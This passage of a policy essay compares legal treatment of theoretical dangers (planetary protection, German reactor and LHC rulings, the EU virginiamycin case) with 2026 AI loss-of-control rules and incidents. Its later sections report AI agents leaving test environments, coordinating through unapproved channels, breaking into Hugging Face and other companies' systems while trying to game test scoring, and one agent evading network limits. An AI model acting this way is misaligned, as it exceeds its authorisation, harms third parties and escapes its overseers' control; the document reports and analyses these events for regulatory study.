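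COSPAR's current policy might not have covered the tardigrades either. For a landing away from the lunar poles, COSPAR asks for a list of substances such as propellant residues and volatile organic materials, and dried animals set in resin don't clearly belong on that list. At the poles it asks for a complete inventory of organic materials, but only above one kilogram. COSPAR has good reasons not to worry much about life on the Moon, but a regulator who wanted to know about every organism on a private spacecraft would have to ask for more than COSPAR does.

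### The argument about cost

Some scientists think the rules for Mars are too strict. In *Nature Geoscience* in 2013, the astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued that Earth microbes had probably reached Mars already, on rocks thrown up by ancient impacts and on earlier spacecraft. They reasoned that the rules are too late if those microbes can live there and unnecessary if they can't. Strict cleaning also makes it expensive to visit the places where native life is most likely. NASA baked the Viking landers for about a day at more than 110 °C, so every component had to withstand that heat.

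In 2019 an independent board commissioned by NASA and chaired by the planetary scientist Alan Stern also found some requirements outdated or unrealistic, and suggested moving much of the Martian surface into a less demanding category. Crewed missions add to the pressure to loosen the rules, because people carry far too many microbes to meet any spore limit. COSPAR says the goals should not be relaxed for crewed missions, but accepts that a crew on Mars cannot work entirely inside closed systems.

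Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and her predecessor John Rummel defended the rules in the same journal. A mission that spends billions of dollars looking for life and finds only bacteria it brought from Earth has wasted the money, and nobody can undo the contamination. The either-or argument is also incomplete, because microbes that arrived on a rock millions of years ago would by now differ genetically from those on a new spacecraft, but if the new ones spread, biologists might struggle to tell the two groups apart or to find any native life among them.

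Critics of the back contamination rules also cite meteorites. Collectors have found several hundred pieces of Mars on Earth, and many more must have fallen over billions of years without any known catastrophe. COSPAR accepts this reasoning for asteroids, comets and icy worlds, and requires no containment for a sample from one of these bodies if equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally. COSPAR does not extend this exemption to Mars.

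It is probably right to treat returned samples differently from Martian meteorites. Most of the meteorites are hard volcanic rocks that were exposed to radiation in space for hundreds of thousands or millions of years. A spacecraft would bring back, in a protected container and in less than a year, soft sediments chosen because they might preserve traces of life. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2009 that the risk was low but could not be shown to be zero.

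Dropping the containment rules would not have made NASA's mission cheap, because it also needed a lander, a rocket that could take off from Mars, and a spacecraft to collect the tubes in orbit.

Others want more protection. A May 2026 study in *Ambio*, summarised in EarthSky's *A lunar quarantine facility to protect from alien microbes?*, proposed examining samples on the Moon before any reached Earth, because no laboratory on Earth is guaranteed to contain an unknown organism. The biologist Anthony Ricciardi, quoted in *Should we store Mars samples on the moon*, rejects the claim that the risk is negligible. A lunar laboratory would cost far more than one in Houston or Hefei. Under current policy it would also need the same containment as one on Earth, since COSPAR treats the Earth and the Moon as one environment so that people can travel freely between them.

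## How courts have treated dangers that exist only in theory

The AEC could require reactor owners to prepare for a broken pipe without persuading a judge that one would ever break. Judges ruled on such dangers when somebody sued, usually a neighbour who wanted more protection or a company that wanted fewer requirements. German case law is especially detailed because the courts there read the constitutional right to life as obliging the state to protect people from dangers that others create.

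German law had long let officials act against a "danger". The legal scholar Marburger (1981) explains that the harm had to be sufficiently likely but not certain, and that officials usually judged the likelihood from everyday experience. Everyday experience doesn't cover reactor meltdowns, so in technical safety law experts have to estimate the likelihood.

### Kalkar and the residual risk

In December 1972 German authorities issued a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. Fast breeders are meant to produce more plutonium than they consume, and this one came out of a programme Wolf Häfele had led at Karlsruhe. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act required the applicant to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology".

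The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. He lost in the local court, but the state's higher administrative court, OVG Muenster, held that section 7 was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders (*Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, 1977). Its judges thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a momentous technology, and they referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

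The German Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) upheld section 7 in *Kalkar Case 1* on 8 August 1978. It compared three standards for safety laws. If the law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, and the law lags behind the technology. A "state of the art" standard does not require general acceptance. Section 7 goes further by adding scientific knowledge. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. The court thought rigid limits in the statute would be a "regression at the expense of safety", whereas the American cooling rule relied on such limits.

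The court also accepted that some risk would remain. Demanding absolute certainty would have ruled out almost every licence for any technology. Instead, the court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, with a stricter standard the worse the harm would be. Serious damage had to be practically excluded by the standards of current science and technology. Any uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason" came from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens had to bear it.

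*Kalkar* therefore set a high standard for accidents that experts can foresee, months before Three Mile Island. But the court ruled only on the statute and did not check whether the reactor met the standard. It left the executive to decide how much residual risk to accept, and "practical reason" sets no numerical limit. Politicians eventually stopped the plant. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished in 1985, but the state's governing party had turned against nuclear power and the reactor never got its operating licence. The project ended in March 1991.

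### Wyhl and suspicion based on theory

The dispute over Wyhl, a planned nuclear plant on the upper Rhine, involved the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel, an accident that the AEC had largely declined to design for. In 1977 a court in Freiburg revoked the plant's first partial licence because the design included no structure to contain a burst. A higher court reversed that decision in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court rejected the opponents' final appeals on 19 December 1985.

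The opponents lost, but the judgment gave the word "precaution" in section 7 a broad meaning. Authorities must consider possible harms even when nobody can confirm or deny the causal connection with current knowledge. Such cases involve only a suspicion of danger, or what the court called a "potential for concern", rather than a danger in the traditional sense. Authorities must also consider protective measures based on "merely theoretical" reflections and calculations, not just on engineering experience.

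The Freiburg ruling would have had judges choose a piece of safety equipment. The Federal Administrative Court instead made the executive responsible for investigating and assessing the risk, and limited judges to checking that work. Later courts have relied on this part of the judgment. In a lawsuit over the Biblis plant, the claimants' lawyer, Wiltrud Rülle-Hengesbach, quotes a court letter of February 2008 that cites *Wyhl* on how far judges may review such decisions. A licensing authority has to take a theoretical suspicion seriously, but because judges' review is narrow, a neighbour who challenges its assessment in court will find it hard to win.

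### An antibiotic in animal feed

European Union law reached a similar position in a case where a company challenged government action. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective. Nobody had proved that virginiamycin in feed had harmed a patient in this way, and Pfizer, which made the product, sued over the ban.

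In case T-13/99, the Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban and set out when authorities may act as a precaution. As quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, the court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. But authorities do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real. Before acting, they must carry out a risk assessment, which estimates how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

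The Union's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health. The Council disagreed, partly because of new Danish experiments on rats. The court allowed the Council to depart from the committee's advice only because the Council had given reasons of comparable scientific quality.

*Pfizer* was about whether a government may act, while *Kalkar* also dealt with when it must. A court that forces an unwilling government to act is setting policy itself, so it has good reason to require more evidence of the danger first.

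### Black holes and cosmic rays

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring about 27 kilometres round on the French-Swiss border, where the European research organisation CERN collides protons at nearly the speed of light. Some theories of gravity allow such collisions to create microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might survive and absorb matter until it eventually consumed the Earth. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

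The dispute had begun in 1999, when Brookhaven, the American laboratory that had produced WASH-740, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider lawsuits, describes a published letter in which Walter Wagner asked about black holes and a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who did not find them credible. A group of physicists then examined the possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and saw no reason to delay the collider.

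CERN's main defence, set out in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), was that natural collisions at higher energies have been happening for billions of years. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit protons in the atmosphere. When two LHC protons of 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) meet head-on, all 14 TeV is available to make new particles. When a proton of energy *E* hits one at rest, much of the energy only carries the debris forward. The available energy is roughly

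√(2 × *E* × *m*)

where *m* is the rest energy of a proton, about 0.00094 TeV. To match the LHC, a cosmic ray therefore needs about 100,000 TeV, and many have more. By the reckoning quoted in SpaceWar's *LHC Switch On Fears Are Completely Unfounded* (2008), cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already done the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

The simple version of this argument has a gap. Debris from a cosmic ray collision keeps moving fast, so a neutral black hole might pass straight through the Earth, while a head-on collision in a collider could leave one moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. CERN's physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have lasted as long as they have. Evidence from the stars also avoids another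 weakness of relying on the Earth's survival, which is that people could only ever observe an Earth that had survived, whatever the odds.

Most physicists doubted that the LHC could make black holes at all, and expected any that appeared to evaporate at once by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted. The cosmic-ray argument was meant to hold even if Hawking was wrong. Cosmic rays striking stars had already provided the kind of long trial that Weinberg thought impossible for reactors.

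### Two refusals to stop the collider

A German woman living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the German government to use its vote at CERN to keep the LHC from exceeding the energies older colliders had reached. She thought the planet had less than five years left in the worst case. The administrative courts rejected her claim, including the court in Münster that had sided with the Kalkar farmer in 1977.

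In *2 BvR 2502/08*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear the complaint on 18 February 2010, but it did not treat the complainant's fear as too remote in principle. It repeated that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows, and added that an outcome of "apocalyptic" size must be practically excluded. If catastrophic harm is a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss, or at least cannot fully exclude, the state must take precautions and end any participation of its own in the activity.

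The complaint failed because the woman had not given a coherent account of how the feared harm would come about, and the size of that harm did not excuse her from giving one. General distrust of physical laws was not enough. She had to address the attempts to refute her claim and could not rely on ideas that contradicted the established knowledge of the field. Some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished and not even worked out in outline. She also could not demand that the state disprove the warning by experiment, since anybody could then block any research by inventing a disaster.

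The judges distinguished the collider case from *Kalkar* because the existence of the hazard was itself in dispute. In *Kalkar*, everyone agreed that a reactor contained deadly radioactivity but disagreed about whether engineers could control it.

In the United States, Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law at issue in the Calvert Cliffs reactor case. They wanted the federal agencies that had helped pay for the LHC to study its environmental effects first. The Act applies to "major Federal actions", and in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii based its decision on the agencies' share of the funding and their control over the project. They had contributed $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, about 9 per cent, and had no vote on CERN's council. The judge concluded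 that she had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether the collider was safe.

Two years later, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court affirmed the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Wagner had no standing to sue because "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The court added that even if it were, the lack of an American study would not have caused "destruction of the earth", and an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN.

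*Sancho* is weak authority on theoretical dangers because the district court's reasoning would have applied equally to a well-supported fear. In practice, neither court had power over CERN. Wagner and Sancho had never properly served it with the lawsuit, and it has immunity from the courts of its member states for its official activities. The German court could consider only what Germany should do, and left open whether the duty to protect extends to an international organisation.

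### What a warning must contain

The German and European rulings support a test that no court has put in one sentence. Under this test, a theoretical danger can justify a legal duty if someone can describe a coherent mechanism for it that is compatible with established science, and if observations have not already shown the fear to be unfounded. Nobody has to show that the harm has happened before or give its exact probability.

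A large pipe break passes easily, because the steel, the pressure and the decay heat are all familiar. A mirror bacterium also passes, because its feared effects follow from known chemistry and it has apparently never arisen in nature. Organisms in Martian soil are a less clear case, because meteorites have brought Martian rock to Earth without known harm but may not have carried anything alive. The collider black hole fails the last condition, even if its mechanism is coherent. Whether AI loss of control passes depends on how specific a mechanism has to be.

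A danger that passes the test still leaves open what the duty should be. Under *Wyhl* the authorities must investigate and consider protective measures, and under *Pfizer* they may ban a product if their assessment supports it. A legislature can also act on weaker grounds than a court would need to compel it to act.

As worded, the 2010 decision requires the state to act on a catastrophe that experts cannot fully exclude, but lets it disregard a minority who merely point out that nobody has disproved their theory. The minority physicists could reply that this made their theory a possibility experts had not excluded. The court answered that most scientists who had studied the scenarios considered them refuted, so the result depended on which experts the court believed.

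### Experts who work for the defendant

Critics of the collider rulings object that the courts relied on CERN's assessment of its own collider. Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues wrote the 2008 safety report while at CERN's Theory Division, though one had a permanent post in Moscow. The American government attached the report to its evidence in Hawaii. A later German ruling, described in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008. CERN's director-general, Robert Aymar, said in a statement quoted by Physics World that with the 2008 report the laboratory had fulfilled "every safety and environmental evaluation necessary".

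John Ellis answered that 20 scientists outside CERN, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, had reviewed the report. Cowen, who reported this for *Science News*, also noted that the report drew on a separate study with an author from the University of California. Ellis's reply is reasonable. The report's argument is also unusually easy to check, since any astronomer can look for old white dwarfs, whereas the AEC's critics could not check its unpublished studies in this way.

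Outside review can still miss a shared mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) describes a flaw in a cosmic-ray argument that had been pivotal to the safety assessment for Brookhaven's collider. Physicists had estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space, and assumed that magnetic fields would slow them until new stars absorbed them. The lesson can be written as a sum:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if the argument is sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if it is flawed) × *P*(flawed)

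Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is one in a trillion if a safety argument is sound and one in a million if it is flawed, and that one such argument in 1,000 is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a billion, a thousand times the risk left by a sound argument. The same was true of reactor shutdown relays, where the chance of a common defect far outweighed everything else. More reviewers help only if they would not all make the same error.

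Judges can check whether officials investigated a danger properly before dismissing it, even if they can't repeat the physics. German courts did so in a case about a store for spent nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel. A neighbour feared a terrorist attack, such as the deliberate crash of an airliner, though no airliner had ever hit a nuclear fuel store. The lower court dismissed the claim, but the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) quashed that ruling in *BVerwG 7 C 39.07* (2008). It held that neighbours could demand protection from such attacks, which did not automatically count as residual risk. In 2013 the lower court revoked the store's licence because the licensing agency had not investigated the attacks thoroughly enough.

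## The legal duties on AI loss of control in 2026

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States began to regulate AI loss of control before any court had to decide whether the fear was too theoretical. By December 2026 the European Union and California had duties in force, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. These duties bind the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, mostly requiring them to write a safety plan, disclose it and report serious incidents.

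### Article 55 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers foreign companies that offer their models there. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes such a risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

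artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the main provision. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article does not name loss of control. That comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which its drafters, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, call a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, but Article 55 binds it all the same for any covered model it offers in the Union.

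Following the Code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### Limits that companies write for themselves

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, the company has to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

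The company then compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. A company may use a different kind of criterion for other risks if tiers don't fit, but it must use tiers for loss of control. It must also leave a safety margin, because a test may not reveal everything a model can do. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

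Companies' risk thresholds under the Code resemble the acceptance criteria for reactor cooling, except that every reactor owner had to meet the same temperature limit, 2,200 °F. Under the Code, one company might set its threshold at a model that evades monitoring in one in 20 simulated trials, and another at one in five. Both could comply if they justified their choices.

The companies' freedom has some limits. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives each company's unredacted framework and a report on each model by about the time of its release. Signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, which gives the office some warning.

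The Code also sets deadlines for the duty to report "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These breaches include cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report.

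The Commission has been able to enforce all this since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that the Commission can also order a recall, and that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

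### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The statute's central concept is "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, an incident counts if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that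 the definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Evading a developer's control therefore meets the definition only if it could cause harm on that scale.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles these risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says the developer must include its own capability thresholds in the framework and review the framework every year. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that such a model will get around the developer's oversight.

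Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these incidents include a loss of control that injures somebody and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Evasion counts under the statute only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

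The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, which makes the framework's commitments enforceable. A company that makes specific commitments therefore has more legal exposure than one that makes vague ones, because vague commitments are harder to break.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

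New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its plan, which neither a published plan nor an incident report can show. To judge whether the plan was strict enough, the auditor would need an outside limit to compare it with.

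The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates no legal duty. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Nobody can sue to make a company comply, but a company that publicly said it followed the accord when it didn't might still face a claim for misleading customers or investors.

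Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have adopted a new binding rule on loss of control between October and early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited by the Financial Times. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report and an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully. The letter also calls for the EU to be able to check what companies declare, because the most demanding duties rely on those declarations.

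### Whether any of these laws sets a safety limit

The duties differ in what a regulator can check. A developer breaches a duty to plan and disclose if the document is missing or false, and a duty to report if the report is late. It breaches a duty to meet a safety limit if its system is too dangerous, even if its paperwork is in order.

| Law | Time to report an incident | Who chooses the acceptable level of risk | Largest fine |
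| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company, subject to the AI Office | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The company | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three sets a measured limit on loss of control. They give no figure for how likely an escape may be, or for what a model must be unable to do before its developer can release it. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations determine which developers the law covers, and California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion determine which harms count as catastrophic.

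European law comes closest, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can take a model off the market if it finds the measures inadequate. It would have to decide this case by case, much as the AEC judged reactors in the 1950s, and a company could dispute each decision.

American legislators considered firmer rules. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that barred the release of unreasonably risky models, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. Even those provisions would have left courts to decide what was reasonable.

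### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security weaknesses when some of them got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the incident to 9 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, these models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July and reached its production systems.

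METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hardwareluxx describes them as looking for the answers to their own test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

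Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that other customer-facing models, datasets and software packages on its site were unaffected. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it, and then moved to contain them.

The episode led Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its test runs. It found that in three of them, the earliest in April, its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed the three cases on 30 July. It had meant to keep the tests offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. One of the models published software that ran on 15 outside systems.

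Three cases in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate is a poor measure of how often a model will leave its test environment if it can, because in most of those runs it may have had no way out. The count also includes only the cases Anthropic found.

On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Google said the model had believed those systems were part of the test. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also listed incidents at Meta and at independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

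OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the limits on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

### Whether the rules reached the tests

In late August, the Commission had asked several developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), who cites a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

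On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It does not appear to have found a breach or imposed a fine by early December.

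It may not have the power to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes. Several lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to the tests. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

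The wording supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would be odd if nothing before release mattered. But the duty to assess a model doesn't cover something the Act doesn't count as a model. The companies' argument is weaker if they were testing a model that was already on sale. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

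Even if the official is right, the developer's duties would begin only once its containment had failed, so the Commission could penalise the developer for an escape but could not require a secure test environment beforehand. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks throughout development, which fills part of this gap while they remain signatories.

California's SB 53 clearly covers models that a company uses internally before any release, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and it is doubtful that the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes. The Code would have given OpenAI five days from 20 July to report the intrusion.

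### Parts of the chain that were missing

By the Bengio panel's definition of loss of control, the agents showed some of the ability to undermine human control. They left environments meant to contain them, entered working systems belonging to others, and at OpenAI hundreds of them coordinated through an unapproved channel. The companies made this possible by running the tests where the agents could reach the internet.

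The agents showed only a narrow tendency to use that ability harmfully. They went far beyond what they were authorised to do, but they seem to have done so to succeed at a test. Neither METR nor the companies appear to have reported agents trying to gain lasting power or prevent their own shutdown.

Regaining control was possible and not extremely costly. None of the published accounts seems to describe copies that kept running where their developers could not reach them. OpenAI contained its agents once it knew about them, and the harm was limited. These incidents were probably "deviations", the mildest of the three degrees that Stix and colleagues proposed.

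The delays are harder to classify. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic took up to three months to discover its own cases. A developer cannot stop an agent it doesn't know is acting, so during the delays the developers had no control in practice, though they could still regain it. The European Code's definition does not require the loss of control to last, so the July incident arguably meets it.

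### Precursors or security failures

People who want stricter rules can cite the incidents against the objection that loss of control is pure speculation. The open letter to EU leaders already calls them "loss-of-control incidents". Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". Their main legal importance is under the *Pfizer* judgment, which does not let authorities act on a purely hypothetical risk. A regulator, who before 2026 could point mainly to laboratory demonstrations of models evading control, can now point to incidents involving real systems that belonged to other people.

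The other reading is that these were ordinary security failures. The companies were testing models for hacking ability, sometimes with safeguards turned down, and had not isolated them properly. Virkkunen has said that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity, and that company statements about AI wiping out humanity might be part of their marketing. If so, the remedy is better isolation, and the law already deals with people who break into computers or carelessly let others do so.

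American federal computer crime law generally punishes intentional access, so it generally would not apply to a company that did not know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but the damages would depend on its losses, which were small. A lawsuit would do little to prevent a much larger incident.

Even if the incidents were security failures, they could still be precursors of something worse. The SARS laboratory infections and the stuck breakers at Salem were such precursors, and both came from ordinary lapses in safety.

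The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes leave a badly isolated test, and that their developers may be slow to notice. They are weak evidence about whether a model would resist being shut down or could survive on its own after escaping, because neither was tested. Better isolation should help show how much of the problem is network security. If escapes become rare once companies have secured their test environments, the problem was mostly network security. OpenAI's escape in September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, suggests otherwise, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case from a training run.

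## What made the earlier rules legitimate

People have accepted rules against unproven dangers and resisted rules against dangers that engineers could describe in detail. NASA isolated three crews in case they carried lunar microbes, which no one had seen. Reactor manufacturers argued for 15 years about whether they needed extra equipment in case the control rods failed to insert. The evidence alone does not explain this difference, because acceptance also depended on who wrote each rule, what it cost and who paid.

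Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defines legitimacy by its function, as a shared belief that people ought to comply with a policy even when it goes against their own interests and they could easily avoid punishment. Without that belief, a government would either be ineffective or have to run a police state. The need for legitimacy also grows with the interests at stake, so a rule that interferes with someone's liberty or property needs much more justification than one that burdens nobody much.

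### Three parts of legitimacy

Scharpf names two sources of this belief. "Input" legitimacy comes from having a say, mainly through elections, and "output" legitimacy comes from policies that solve common problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the process in between: whether officials answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see how those decisions were made, and whether organised groups can take part. Both were writing about the European Union, but their ideas can be applied to any safety rule by asking who had a say in it, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the rule worked.

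A good answer to one question does not fully make up for a bad answer to another. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, concludes that good procedure is indispensable but no substitute for the other two kinds of legitimacy.

It is hard to tell whether a rule against a catastrophe that has never happened worked, because if fifty years pass without one, the rule may have prevented it or there may have been nothing to prevent. A fairer test is whether the precaution would have worked if the danger had been real. Emergency cooling passed a version of this test in the Idaho experiments, but the Apollo quarantine would probably have failed it.

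The legitimacy of a rule also doesn't depend on whether the danger was real. The AEC was right to worry that a reactor core could melt, but it withheld its own damage estimates from the people who lived near reactors. NIH followed a better procedure, revising its rules in public meetings as results came in, even though the worst fears about K-12 bacteria turned out to be mostly unfounded.

### Six possible conditions

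The earlier cases suggest six conditions that might make people accept a rule of this kind:

- Established science allows the mechanism of harm.
- The rule names a scenario and sets a measurable limit.
- The law has a point of control over the activity.
- The cost is bounded, or those who bear it get something in return.
- The public or independent experts can examine the rule and the evidence for it.
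- Officials can relax the rule when the evidence changes.

| Condition | Reactor pipe break, 1973–74 | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Dangerous pathogen research, 2026 | Planetary protection, since 1967 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | Yes: engineers understood decay heat and pressurised pipes | Partly: gut bacteria and tumour viruses were familiar, but not in combination | Yes for viruses, which already cause pandemics; mirror organisms rest on theory | Weak: nobody knew of any organism beyond Earth |
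| Scenario and limit | Yes: a complete break, and 2,200 °F | Partly: a survival limit for weakened bacteria, but several scenarios | Weak: seven outcomes and no number | Partly: spore counts for Mars landers, but no figure for an escape on Earth |
| Point of control | Yes: the operating licence | Partly: grants, which companies did not need | Partly: federal money | Partly: launch approvals and NASA's agreements, but no inspectors |
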